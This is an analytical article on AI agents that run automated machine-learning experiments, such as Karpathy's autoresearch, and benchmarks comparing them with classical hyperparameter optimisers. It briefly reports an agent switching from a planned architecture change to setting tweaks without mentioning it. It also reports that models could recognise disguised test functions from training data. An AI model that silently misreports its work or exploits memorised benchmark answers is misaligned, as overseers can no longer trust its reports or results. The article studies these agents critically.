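Many of the other gains were small, and here the random seed becomes a problem. Suppose that the agent makes 100 changes and none of them does anything. The scores still differ from run to run, with some standard deviation $\sigma$. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of the 100 will on average look better than the true value by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k \le 100} Z_k\Big]\,\sigma \approx 2.5\,\sigma,$$

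where each $Z_k$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The factor grows slowly with the number of trials. It is 1.03 for four trials and 1.77 for sixteen, as Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate, and it reaches only about 3.2 for a thousand.

A keep-or-discard loop selects this lucky run automatically, because it compares every new score with the old score of the best version so far. When all versions are equally good, trial number $n$ beats the starting run and every earlier trial with probability $1/(n+1)$. These probabilities add up to 4.2 over 100 trials, so the agent would keep about four changes that do nothing, and the log would look like steady progress. The agent would keep fewer if most changes did harm. Real improvements can raise the number, because useless variations of each improved version can then beat its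 score by luck.

The confidence intervals that Chavarro Polania reports imply that $\sigma$, the spread between seeds, is about 0.003 and 0.006 for the two best configurations after five minutes, about 0.0025 for the best configuration after ten minutes, and around 0.001 after an hour. Karpathy's H100 reached a score of 0.998 in five minutes, which took the A100 between ten minutes and an hour. The spread in his sessions was therefore perhaps between 0.001 and 0.0025, though this is only a guess.

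With 100 trials, luck would then contribute at most 0.0025 to 0.006 bits per byte on average, because the winning trial can't be luckier than the luckiest one. The 89-trial session gained 0.0206 bits per byte, so luck could account for up to 12% of the gain at the low end of that range or up to 30% at the high end. The rest should appear again in a rerun.

The effect of a single change is much less certain. When the agent compares two runs, both results are noisy, so their difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, or 0.0035 if $\sigma$ is 0.0025. A true gain of 0.001 is too small to distinguish from that noise. The agent can also accept harmful changes. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes the model worse by exactly one standard deviation of that difference. It passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, it looks on average like an improvement of half a standard deviation.

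In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) tested a change that could not affect performance, renaming a variable. Their check ran the old and new versions once each and accepted any improvement, however small. It accepted the renamed variable in 8 of 20 trials, close to the half that theory predicts.

Repeating runs and requiring a minimum improvement help most when done together. With $m$ fresh runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between their mean scores falls to $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. The table assumes $\sigma = 0.0025$ and normally distributed scores.

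| Rule | Accepts a change that does nothing | Accepts a real gain of 0.006 | Runs per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, any improvement | 50% | 96% | 2 |
| One run each, at least 0.003 better | 20% | 80% | 2 |
| Three runs each, at least 0.003 better | 7% | 93% | 6 |
| Five runs each, at least 0.003 better | 3% | 97% | 10 |

Without a minimum, extra runs don't help reject useless changes, because a change with no effect looks like an improvement half the time, however precise the measurement. A minimum without extra runs rejects real gains. The last rule handles both problems well, but it would leave time for only ten comparisons a night. It takes less time to run everything once and then repeat only the apparent winners on new seeds, ignoring their first scores. Four more runs of each of the 15 changes in the release chart would have taken five hours, or ten with matching runs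 of the versions they replaced.

Stricter rules for accepting changes may still not produce a better final model. Hu and Tang tested several in loops where language models rewrite their own instructions, and over a whole run none reliably beat the simple rule of keeping any change that improves the score. One possible reason is that, under the simple rule, a lucky high score already makes later changes harder to accept. Their noise came from small sets of test questions rather than from random seeds, so the result may not apply here. Fresh measurements do, however, give a figure for the total gain that isn't inflated by lucky scores.

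### Warmup and seed 137

Not all of the agent's changes worked again on a later night. It had kept a 5% warmup in an earlier session, but the same change didn't improve the score in the 126-trial session. A random seed of 137 didn't help either. "These things are fragile," Karpathy wrote, as quoted by adlrocha.

The gain from warmup may have been chance, or warmup may have helped the old version of the network but not the new one, which had changed in the meantime. A single rerun isn't enough to tell which. The seed is a clearer case. Nothing about the number 137 could make a model learn better, so its advantage in one run had no reason to carry over to another.

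After about 60 trials with hardly any progress, The New Guard's agent ran the same configuration with a different seed and concluded that score differences of up to 0.005 were noise. It then kept a change that had improved the score by 0.003, even though this was within that range.

Repeated use of the same validation text is a second source of false progress, and changing the seed doesn't help with it. Karpathy has also acknowledged this risk.

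### From 12 layers to 24

The strongest evidence that the agent found real improvements is that its changes also sped up the training of a larger model. The nanochat project publishes its "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight H100s need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on CORE. CORE is a combined score from 22 tests. Karpathy ran a private version of autoresearch for about two days on a 12-layer model, then applied the changes to a 24-layer one. The time to GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

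Accounts of the search differ. Kahn and gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) both report about 700 trials and 20 successful changes, while BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights* reports 276 and 29. At five minutes each, 700 trials run one after another would take 58 hours, though the private version may have run some in parallel. If each trial occupied the eight-card machine for five minutes, as nanochat suggests for 12-layer experiments, the search cost between $550 and $1,400 at $24 an hour. The faster recipe saves about $5 per training run.

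CORE scores are noisy. Karpathy trained the 2.02-hour model seven times with the same command and got scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, averaging 0.2571. Three of the seven runs fell short of the score to beat, 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.2690. If the new runs vary as much as the old ones did, the difference is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The new models also trained on about 8% less text, 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 9.5. The CORE score left room to cut training further, but the validation score had little margin left, at 0.71808 against 0.71854.

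This is a good test because the agent had selected its changes by their effect on the validation loss of a smaller model. There is no reason to expect changes that helped only by chance in those short runs to improve the CORE score of a model twice as deep. But it tests all 20 changes at once, so a few could easily be useless. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes the gains as additive, which makes it less likely that one or two changes produced the whole improvement.

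Earlier work by people probably made the transfer easier. In nanochat a single number, the depth, determines the width, the learning rates, the length of training and most other settings, and Karpathy accepts only changes that work at every depth. After the batch-size experiment in February, he had also added a rule that calculates the batch size from the depth. Without such rules, settings tuned on a 12-layer model could easily be wrong for a 24-layer one.

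In earlier entries on the leaderboard, less precise arithmetic had cut the time by 4% and a larger batch by 5%. The agent's 11% cut was larger than either, and it came on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. The biggest earlier step, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, came mostly from new training text, a dataset called ClimbMix. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success until a contributor with the username ddudek found this one. An agent running the public version of autoresearch could not have made that change, because the data are outside its search space.

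Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, has reported a larger gain from the same loop. According to Kahn, Lütke posted that the agent ran 37 experiments overnight on a model for internal company data and improved its performance by 19%. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. The best of 37 equal candidates lies about 2.1 standard deviations above the average, so identical runs would need a standard deviation of around 9% to produce such a gain. But Lütke's summary is the only source, and it doesn't show how well tuned the model was to begin with. A poorly tuned model is much easier to improve than nanochat. Lütke also used a variant of the loop on Liquid, Shopify's template software, to optimise ordinary code rather than train a model. Willison (2026) reports that it made parsing and rendering 53% faster.

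### AutoML under another name?

Kahn reports that Karpathy told critics who saw the loop as only AutoML that the older neural architecture search was "totally useless by comparison". Karpathy said autoresearch uses "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code", which learns from its earlier trials and can look things up online.

Zoph and Le's controller, TPE and CMA-ES also learn from previous experiments, so this does little to distinguish autoresearch. Its ability to edit arbitrary code is a stronger distinction, though AutoML-Zero and Primer also searched over programs. Those searches made random changes, and AutoML-Zero needed trillions of candidates. A language model was trained on a lot of code for training models and many papers about it, so it can propose a sensible edit to a 630-line program on the first try.

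The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) describes two oversights in Karpathy's code that the agent found during the two-day run: a multiplier was missing from the attention mechanism, and nothing was regularising the value embeddings, an extra set of vectors that feed into attention. An ordinary optimiser could not have fixed them, because nobody had made a setting for either. Once someone has noticed the gap and added a setting, any optimiser can find a good value for it.

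Most of the time the agent tried less ambitious changes. Karpathy concedes that without more specific instructions it falls back on something close to hyperparameter tuning, and says he briefly considered calling the project "autotune". The New Guard's agent twice planned a complicated change to the architecture, then switched to adjusting settings without mentioning it.

Instructions can change what the agent tries. For a second round on nanochat, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, the code from a public contest in fast training. The agent still did a lot of tuning, but it also added new pieces of architecture, including a gate that mixes a little of the previous token into each token. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. A search over a list of settings would not have produced this code, but the ideas in it came from people.

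The critics are therefore right about much of what the agent did in the first sessions, including the change that helped most, but Karpathy is right that the set-up allows much more. To test whether the extra freedom is worth having when the budget is fixed, Ferreira and colleagues ran agents and classical optimisers on the same training code.

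## Agents against classical optimisers in the same search space

Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 settings from `train.py`, the constants whose names are in capital letters. Thirteen are numbers, including the depth, two batch sizes and four learning rates, and the last is a choice among six patterns of short-range and long-range attention. They set a range for each number by hand. Every search started from Karpathy's settings, which scored about 0.991 bits per byte on their graphics card. Each search had 24 hours of training time, split into five-minute trials, and they repeated it with three random seeds.

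An agent that may change only these 14 settings has the same search space as the classical optimisers, so the best achievable score is the same for both. Apart from noise, any difference in their final scores comes from how close each got to that best score.

### How TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES choose the next trial

All three optimisers use only the scores of earlier trials, so they use no knowledge of what a parameter such as the learning rate does.

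TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, sorts the earlier trials by score and splits them into a good group, say the best fifth, and the rest. Write $\ell(c)$ for how densely the good trials cover the area around a configuration $c$, and $g(c)$ for how densely the others do. TPE draws some candidates from $\ell$ and runs the one with the largest ratio

$$\frac{\ell(c)}{g(c)}.$$

Suppose 6 of the 10 good trials had a learning rate between 0.02 and 0.04, but only 5 of the 40 others did. The ratio for that range is 0.6/0.125, or 4.8, so TPE will probably sample from it again. TPE usually estimates the densities one setting at a time, so it can miss two settings that help only in combination.

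SMAC, short for sequential model-based algorithm configuration, fits a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each predict the score from the settings. The trees' average prediction is $\mu(c)$, and their disagreement gives a standard deviation $s(c)$. If $y^*$ is the best score so far, SMAC looks for the configuration with the largest expected improvement,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; y^* - Y)\big], \qquad Y \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(c),\, s(c)^2\big).$$

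Greater uncertainty raises a candidate's expected improvement, which SMAC uses to choose what to run next. Suppose the best score so far is 0.980, where lower is better. A candidate predicted at 0.979 with a standard deviation of 0.001 has an expected improvement of 0.0011, while one predicted at 0.982 with a standard deviation of 0.006 has an expected improvement of 0.0015. SMAC would run the second candidate, even though it will probably score worse than the current best.

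CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws its trials from a cloud of configurations and moves the cloud:

$$c = m + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C).$$

CMA-ES draws its trials from a normal distribution. The mean $m$ is the centre of the distribution, the step size $\sigma$ sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix $C$ sets its shape. After each group of trials, CMA-ES moves $m$ towards the better ones and stretches $C$ in their direction. It increases $\sigma$ if $m$ keeps moving the same way and reduces it if $m$ moves back and forth. If the good trials combine a larger batch with a higher learning rate, later draws will tend to raise both together.

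### The scores after 24 hours

The table gives the average best score over three seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds. Lower is better.

| Method | What it may change | Best score | Spread | Trials | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 317 | 11% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 431 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 336 | 16% |
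| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 568 | 56% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 289 | 1% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | Any training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 324 | 12% |
| Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any training code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 | 308 | 3% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 302 | 5% |

The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. After 289 trials it had improved on Karpathy's starting point by less than 0.001. Ferreira and colleagues also measured how far each method moved between consecutive trials, with every setting scaled to run from 0 to 1. The agent made small adjustments to the defaults for the whole day, moving 0.057 on average, compared with 0.413 for TPE.

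Qwen3.5-27B, the mid-sized open-weight model behind this agent, did better when it could rewrite the program. It still finished 0.0046 behind TPE, and the classical methods found configurations as good as the agent's about four times as fast. As in the early architecture searches, the wider space contained the narrower one, so the agent fell behind because it searched less effectively.

These agents had much less to work with than Karpathy's. On each trial, the model received the task, the earlier results and, in the code version, the best program so far, and it had to return a new configuration or a complete new file in a single response. It had no tools and could not look anything up, and Ferreira and colleagues had switched off Qwen's thinking mode. Karpathy's agent lowered the score by 0.028 over two nights, a larger drop than any method in this benchmark achieved from its own starting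 point. The comparison is loose because Karpathy's result came from a single run on a different graphics card, but the difference makes the benchmark a poor guide to what a fully equipped agent can do.

### Trials that ran out of memory

The ranges allow up to 24 layers, three times the depth of Karpathy's network, as well as much wider networks and larger batches. Many combinations need more than the 80 gigabytes of memory available for training, which crashes the program. Ferreira and colleagues recorded each crash as a score of 100, about a hundred times worse than a normal result, so that the optimisers would learn to avoid such combinations.

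The optimisers respond differently to that number. In TPE, crashed trials join the poor group and raise $g$ around them, which lowers the ratio there. CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the trials, so a score of 100 has the same effect as any other last-place score. In SMAC, a few scores of 100 among values near 1 can make the trees' predictions for neighbouring configurations vary widely, which raises the expected improvement. This may be why SMAC kept running out of memory in 36% of its trials, though Ferreira and colleagues did not test this explanation.

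Their results fit poorly with their conclusion that avoiding crashes matters more than trying varied configurations. The agent confined to the 14 settings crashed least and came last, while SMAC crashed in more than a third of its trials and came second among the classical methods.

Crashes also took little time, because a failed trial stopped within 30 seconds. Random search crashed in 56% of its 568 trials, which left about 250 completed runs. TPE completed about 280. A difference of 30 runs can't explain a gap of 0.0105 in the final score, so most of TPE's advantage must come from choosing better configurations among those that fit in memory. A high crash rate is probably a sign that a search isn't learning from its results. Two other methods in the benchmark use a language model to predict scores. One received every result and the other received every result except the crashes, yet they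 crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search.

The ranges people choose also affect this comparison. If Ferreira and colleagues had capped depth at 12 layers, random search would have wasted fewer trials and the classical optimisers would have had less to learn. The agents would have gained little from the cap, since they already stayed near the defaults.

### Centaur: CMA-ES with a language model on some trials

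CMA-ES uses no knowledge of how Transformers work, and the language models seemed to keep poor track of their earlier results. Centaur, which Ferreira and colleagues designed, combines the two. CMA-ES proposes a configuration on every trial. On 30% of trials, chosen at random, a language model receives that proposal together with CMA-ES's mean, step size and covariance matrix, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials. It may then replace the proposal with its own, and it nearly always does. CMA-ES updates its search distribution from every result, including those from configurations the language model chose.

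In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch of 133,143 tokens. The language model replaced these with short-range attention in every layer, which saves memory, and a batch of 131,072 tokens, a power of two that suits the hardware. It also raised one of the learning rates. The revised configuration achieved a new best score for that search.

With Opus 4.6, Centaur averaged 0.9739, the best result in the original benchmark. It reached 0.9763 with Qwen3.5-27B and 0.9766 with a model of only 0.8 billion parameters. CMA-ES alone scored 0.9785, but its three seeds ranged from 0.9741 to 0.9829, so its best run almost matched Centaur's average with Opus.

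Centaur's benefit over CMA-ES is unproven for the small models. With the tiny model, the difference between the two methods is 0.0019, slightly less than its standard error of about 0.0021. With Opus, the difference is 0.0046, about twice its standard error. This suggests a benefit, but each method was run with only three seeds.

Ferreira and colleagues also cite the language model's 6 of the 24 improvements in one search as evidence that the model adds something. But the model chose 88 of the 275 trials counted, and its trials set a new best 7% of the time, compared with 10% for those chosen by CMA-ES. The model's suggestions could still help indirectly, by moving the distribution CMA-ES samples from to a better region of the search space.

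Giving the model more of the trials eventually worsened the score. With Qwen3.5-27B taking 80% of them, it was 0.9902, about as bad as the agent on its own. The tiny model did best with only 10%, at 0.9744, nearly level with Opus at 30%. It is probably too small to encode much about training Transformers, and on its own it had hardly improved on the defaults. Perhaps an occasional jump to a configuration with round, conventional values is enough to keep CMA-ES from drifting. A useful control would replace the model's suggestions with random changes to the best configuration so far, but the benchmark does not include one.

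### A gap of 0.0002

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical optimisers and that even frontier models editing code do not beat them. The second claim rests on TPE's 0.9768 against 0.9770 for Opus 4.6. With three seeds each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0019^2+0.0027^2}{3}} \approx 0.0019,$$

nearly ten times the gap. Separating two methods this close would take roughly 1,100 seeds of each, at 24 hours a seed. The result is a tie.

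TPE's lead over Qwen editing code is 0.0046, or 1.6 standard errors, so it isn't certain either. Its lead over the agent confined to the 14 settings is 0.0136, about 12 standard errors, which is too large to be chance. But this shows only that one mid-sized model, with its thinking mode off, searches a list of settings badly.

In May 2026 Ferreira and colleagues extended the benchmark to between five and eight seeds and added newer Claude models. Opus 4.6 editing code now had a slightly better average than TPE, as did Opus 4.7 when confined to the 14 settings, the condition in which Qwen had lost to random search. If the methods were equal, differences of this size would arise by chance about 40% of the time, so the result is still a tie. TPE's own average improved by about 0.0004 with the additional seeds, twice its original lead over Opus. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did not reproduce the advantage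 of Opus 4.6, but with five seeds each that could also be chance.

The 24-hour budget also excludes the time the language models take to generate their answers. TPE chooses a trial in a fraction of a second, while a code-editing agent writes out the whole training program again. If that took a minute, an agent with five-minute trials would complete a sixth fewer of them in a day. For trials lasting several hours, the delay would hardly matter, and a method that needs fewer trials would be worth using even if it took longer to choose each one.

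Later models may also have an advantage because their training data could include these results. Ferreira and colleagues removed their detailed logs from the public repository because a future model trained on them could score well without searching. That concern is reasonable given the findings of Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*. They disguised standard mathematical test functions by renaming the parameters and moving the optimum, but an agent using Opus 4.8 still recognised some of them from the pattern of scores and used prior knowledge of them. Karpathy's winning changes have been public since March 2026, so a newer model that goes straight to a smaller batch may be reproducing a change from its training data.

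### The same contest on other tasks

One training program is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHPOBench*, ran language models and classical optimisers on 30 tasks taken from recent research code, from image recognition to forecasting. All of them could choose only from the same listed settings. Each task starts from a baseline configuration and has a target result taken from the original paper or code. The score is

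$$\frac{\text{final result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{target} - \text{baseline}},$$

cut off at −1 and 1, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means reaching the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305. Random search scored −0.034 and TPE −0.113, so both made the model worse on average. Small language models did little better than the classical methods. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scored 0.030.

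The rules favour the agents, though. Each method had only five trials, and common versions of TPE choose about their first ten at random, so TPE may never have used its densities. Huai and colleagues also scored the last trial rather than the best one. An agent can return to its best configuration at the end, while random search always tries a new one. The agents could read the logs of earlier runs as well as the scores. The benchmark does establish that, with very few trials, a strong model's knowledge of sensible settings helps a lot.

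That knowledge matters less, relative to systematic search, as the number of trials grows. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), CMA-ES did slightly better on average than a language model at tuning XGBoost, a popular program for predicting from tables of data. CMA-ES found unconventional configurations that the language model would not have suggested.

Brunzema and colleagues tested several ways of combining agents and classical optimisers, using Opus 4.8 and ten seeds. Their classical baseline was Ax, a Bayesian optimiser that, like SMAC, predicts the scores of untried configurations and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions. They compared it with Centaur and with LLAMBO, which here meant a language model that read a table of past trials and proposed the next one. They also built Sara, a system in which an agent runs a Bayesian optimiser as a tool. The agent can ask for a suggestion,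 narrow the ranges, check how reliable the predictions are, or ignore the optimiser and choose a configuration itself. The next table shows the median distance from the best possible result on three neural-network tuning tasks, where lower is better.

| Task | Ax | LLAMBO | Centaur | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 1.30 | 1.21 | 2.78 | 1.21 |
| Covertype | 3.63 | 3.38 | 9.36 | 3.50 |
| Dionis | 3.01 | 4.95 | 15.57 | 2.60 |

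Centaur came last on all three, even though it used a newer language model than the one that had won Ferreira and colleagues' benchmark. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that Centaur wastes the early trials, when the model's knowledge would help most, because it starts with CMA-ES alone and uses the model only at a fixed rate. Combining the two kinds of search remains viable, but Centaur's way of doing it does not seem to generalise.

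The language model helped Sara when given a description of the task. Sara then found good configurations sooner than Ax, but it did about as well as Ax on disguised test functions, which came without a description. When Brunzema and colleagues removed the Bayesian optimiser and left the agent to work out its own method, the agent fell behind on unfamiliar functions with 12 or 16 settings.

None of these tests lets the agent change the program, which classical optimisers cannot do. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) let agents do this, and used much stronger models. It set nine targets for Karpathy's training program, such as the fewest parameters or the shortest training time that still keeps the score below 1.05 bits per byte. Each search had 100 trials of up to ten minutes. Six agent systems using Claude Opus 5 could edit the code, while TPE could only adjust a predefined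 list of settings.

TPE came last on all nine targets. It cut the number of parameters from 50.3 million to 26.4 million, while the best agent system reached 13.2 million. TPE reduced training time from 600 seconds to 510, while the best agents reduced it to 210. An agent running a plain keep-or-discard loop came second overall, ahead of several more elaborate systems.

Chen and colleagues attribute TPE's poor showing to its specialisation in Karpathy's original task, but TPE is a general method that long predates that task. Its list of settings is the more likely obstacle, because no learning rate or batch size can make a network reuse its own layers. An agent did this in a version of the parameter task with a looser quality limit, storing one block of layers and applying it eight times. TPE had a much more restricted search space, so its last place is weak evidence of how well it searches,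 but it does show the value of being free to edit code. That freedom made no measurable difference in lowering the loss of a program that Karpathy had already tuned, with the models of early 2026, but it made a very large difference in meeting targets that the program was never designed for, with a model released in July 2026.

### 10,469 experiments on dashcam video

In the dashcam study discussed earlier, Li examines the kinds of choices agents make when they can pick from a list of architectures as well as adjust training settings. Li claims in the title that the agents did more than tune hyperparameters. The main evidence is an analysis of variance, which divides the differences between scores into a part associated with a given grouping and a remainder.

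Li grouped the experiments by feature extractor, or backbone, and by the part that processes the features over time, the encoder. If group $g$ has $n_g$ experiments with an average score $\bar{y}_g$, and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all experiments, the share of the variance that goes with the grouping is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g - \bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Li concludes from 838 experiments in 12 groups, all run after the last bug fix, that architecture explains 94% of the differences in performance and hyperparameters explain only 6%.

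The formula includes the group sizes $n_g$, so the share of variance that architecture explains depends on how often the agents tried each one. In an invented case, two architectures average 0.90 and 0.60, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If half the runs use each one, architecture explains 90% of the variance. If 95% of the runs use the better one, it explains 63%. Li's agents sampled very unevenly, and when Li drew ten experiments from each of 11 groups, the share fell from 94% to 50%. The effect is real, since chance alone would produce only about 9%, but the abstract gives only the larger figure.

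Most of the effect comes from the choice of backbone. All of the top 100 experiments used V-JEPA 2, which was trained on video, while 92 of the bottom 100 used versions of DINOv3, which was trained on still images. Among the experiments with V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained just 3.5% of the variance. When a search space contains one very good option and one very bad one, the choice between options will always look important, whatever the search method.

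People wrote the list of options, which included six backbones. A program picking evenly at random among the six would have had a better than 99.9% chance of trying V-JEPA 2 within 50 trials. The agents first proposed it after about ten days, which was slow if it was available from the start, though it isn't clear that it was. Li describes the winning combination of V-JEPA 2 with an encoder called Zipformer as one that no human had proposed, which is true only in the sense that people had listed both without pairing them.

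Li's second data set, dashcam video from FedEx vehicles, shows this more clearly. Backbone and encoder together explained about 75% of the variance, and a different backbone, SigLIP2, had the best average. These 31 experiments were random draws with no agent involved, though Li takes the results as confirmation that the system discovers architectures suited to the task. The analysis of variance describes the search space, and it would give a high figure for any search that sampled the space widely enough. As with the random architectures of 2019, the agents have to be tested against random choice in the same space.

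The rise in the best score over the campaign doesn't settle the question, because bugs were fixed along the way. Li fits the best score after $N$ experiments with a curve of the form $a - bN^{-c}$, where a larger $c$ means faster progress. Over the whole campaign $c$ was 0.34, though the curve fitted poorly, and after the last bug fix it was 0.11. Halving the remaining distance to $a$ takes $2^{1/c}$ times as many experiments, which is about 8 times as many for the first value of $c$ and about 550 for the second.

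Li compared the agents directly with a fresh random search, which trained 172 configurations drawn evenly from the whole space. After 50 trials, the best random configuration had an average precision of 0.965, compared with 0.985 for the agents. But Li started counting the agents' 50 trials only after the last bug fix. By then the agents had seen the results of more than 7,000 earlier experiments and had settled on V-JEPA 2, while random search started from nothing. Many of the earlier scores were wrong, but they were accurate enough to identify the best backbone. The comparison shows that agents with weeks of experience choose better than chance, but not that agents without it can find good models in 50 trials.

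Li ran TPE only to pick from the 3,003 configurations that the agents had already produced and scored, so the study does not compare TPE's own search with the agents'. TPE reached 0.987 after 50 picks, and random picks from the same pool reached 0.988. Both scores are higher than the agents' 0.985, but they don't show that either method searches better, because both relied on configurations the agents had found.

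Li reports 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign, but also reports that the agents reached 0.985 within 50 experiments of the same campaign. Both figures can't come from the same measurement, because the best of 10,469 experiments can't be worse than the best of 50 among them. Li doesn't explain the difference. One score may come from the validation videos and the other from the test videos, since the system scored models on both, but this is a guess. The gap of 0.020 between the agents and random search can therefore be used only to compare those two, and with 177 validation videos and 139 test videos, a few clips could account for a good part of it.

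Li also has an interest in the outcome. The experiments ran on Orze, open-source software for automated research, and the paper's contact address carries Orze's name. However, the paper discloses the bugs, the balanced analysis and the agents' head start, and those disclosures are the main reason readers can tell that the 94% is weak evidence about the agents.

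## Three training recipes at Carnegie Mellon: what memory and divided roles add

Most of the agents described so far worked alone on a single program. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University gave teams of agents three programs to improve and let the agents read one another's results. No human chose an experiment, edited the code or repaired a failed run during the 1,197 trials. The researchers also repeated one task without divided roles, and again without the shared record of past trials, to see how much each contributed.

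### How the agents shared the work

Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, but each had a different brief. The largest task had ten specialists, including separate ones for the architecture, the optimiser and the tokenizer. The other two tasks had five each.

A specialist starts a session by reading the record, which lists the best results so far, a summary of earlier ideas and their outcomes, and the ten most recent trials. The specialist then edits the training code, checks that the new version is valid, and submits it with a one-sentence hypothesis and a predicted change in score. The evaluator runs the trial and adds the result to the record, along with the error message if the program crashed. Most sessions end after one trial and the next one starts afresh, so agents rely almost entirely on the record.

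Agents may also build on an earlier version that isn't the current best. This lets them find changes that help only in combination, which a plain keep-or-discard loop usually misses.

People still made many of the decisions. They chose the roles and wrote background notes for each task. According to its instructions, the architecture specialist's past successes came from structural changes, and an idea that changes only one number probably belongs to another specialist. The agents could also search the web, and on one task they had a library of other people's solutions.

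### Three gains from three starting points

| Task | Main limits | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf, bits per byte | 16 MB file, ten minutes of training on eight H100s | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 0.81% lower |
| NanoChat-D12, CORE score | 90 minutes on eight H100s | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 38.7% higher |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96, training time | At least 96% accuracy | 26.36 s | 25.15 s | 4.59% less |

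The percentage improvement was 48 times larger on NanoChat-D12 than on Parameter Golf, but this ratio doesn't measure how much better the agents did, because the percentages use different scales and depend heavily on how well tuned each program was at the start.

Parameter Golf was the best tuned of the three. According to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the contest drew more than 1,000 participants and 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority of entrants mentioned using coding agents. Paudel and Sheshappanavar show that the easy gains ran out quickly, with the best verified score falling from 1.2244 to about 1.12 in the first five days, to 1.064 over the next 30, and to 1.058 in the last eight days.

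Ning and colleagues started from a public record of 1.0810. Measured from OpenAI's original program instead, the same final score would be a 12.4% improvement. By 22 April, the date of one of the sessions they print, contestants had already brought the record to about 1.064, well ahead of the agents' final score. The contest had far more people and computers behind it.

The benefit of individual techniques also depends on the starting point. Entries that used Brotli, a compression method, scored 0.149 better on average than entries without it, but Paudel and Sheshappanavar found no such advantage among the 429 entries already below 1.10. Some of that shrinkage is automatic, because restricting both groups to good scores leaves less room for a difference. Entries that blended in predictions from simple counts of token sequences kept an advantage of 0.080 in this group. But that puts their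 average below 1.02, better than any verified score, so the apparent exception depends on scores that OpenAI had not confirmed.

Part of the 0.81% gain could also come from different hardware or software, because Ning and colleagues compared their results with the published 1.0810 and did not rerun that program on their own machines. These differences probably don't explain most of the gain. In their weakest run, 200 trials starting from the same program never got below 1.0774, so the program itself is unlikely to score much better than that on their machines. At least 0.005 of the 0.0088 gain would then come from the agents' changes.

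Airbench96 is a program that trains a small image network as fast as possible. The agents removed most of the accuracy checks that ran during training, cut the number of passes through the data from 45 to 42, and raised the learning rate. Trial 60 took 25.165 seconds but reached only 95.956% accuracy, so the evaluator rejected it. Trial 70 used a shorter warmup and passed with 96.008%.

That margin amounts to less than one of the 10,000 test images. Each figure is an average over ten seeds, but if this network varies as much between seeds as the ones Yang and colleagues tested, that average could still shift by about 0.05 percentage points. The final program might well fail if the same test were repeated. The search ran 97 trials, 81 of which missed the threshold, so it had many chances to find one that passed by luck.

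### From a slow attention path to eleven times as much text

NanoChat-D12 is a 12-layer version of nanochat, the chatbot program that Karpathy's agent had also worked on. Its score, CORE, comes from *DataComp-LM* (2024) and covers 22 tests, such as school science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. If $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on test $i$ and $r_i$ is the accuracy from random guessing, then

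$$\text{CORE}=\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\frac{a_i-r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

On each test, guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that gets 40% on a four-choice test, where guessing gets 25%, scores 0.2. *MoME* (2026) confirms that nanochat's own evaluator weights all the tests equally.

A 38.7% higher CORE score therefore reflects a smaller percentage increase in correct answers. If every test had four choices, accuracy would have risen from 37.1% to 41.8%, or about 13% more correct answers. The agents closed about two-thirds of the gap between the starting model and GPT-2, which scores 0.2565.

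Most of the gain came from one chain of trials. The starting model repeated a pattern of three short-range attention layers followed by one long-range layer. On the machines at Carnegie Mellon, the short-range layers ran through a slow general-purpose routine, while the long-range layers used a fast one called Flash SDPA. This made the short-range layers a bottleneck, even though they should need less computation because they compare each token with fewer others. In trial 7 the systems specialist found the problem and made all 12 layers long-range. CORE rose from 0.1618 to 0.1695, and the record now showed that the run finished with a lot of time to spare.

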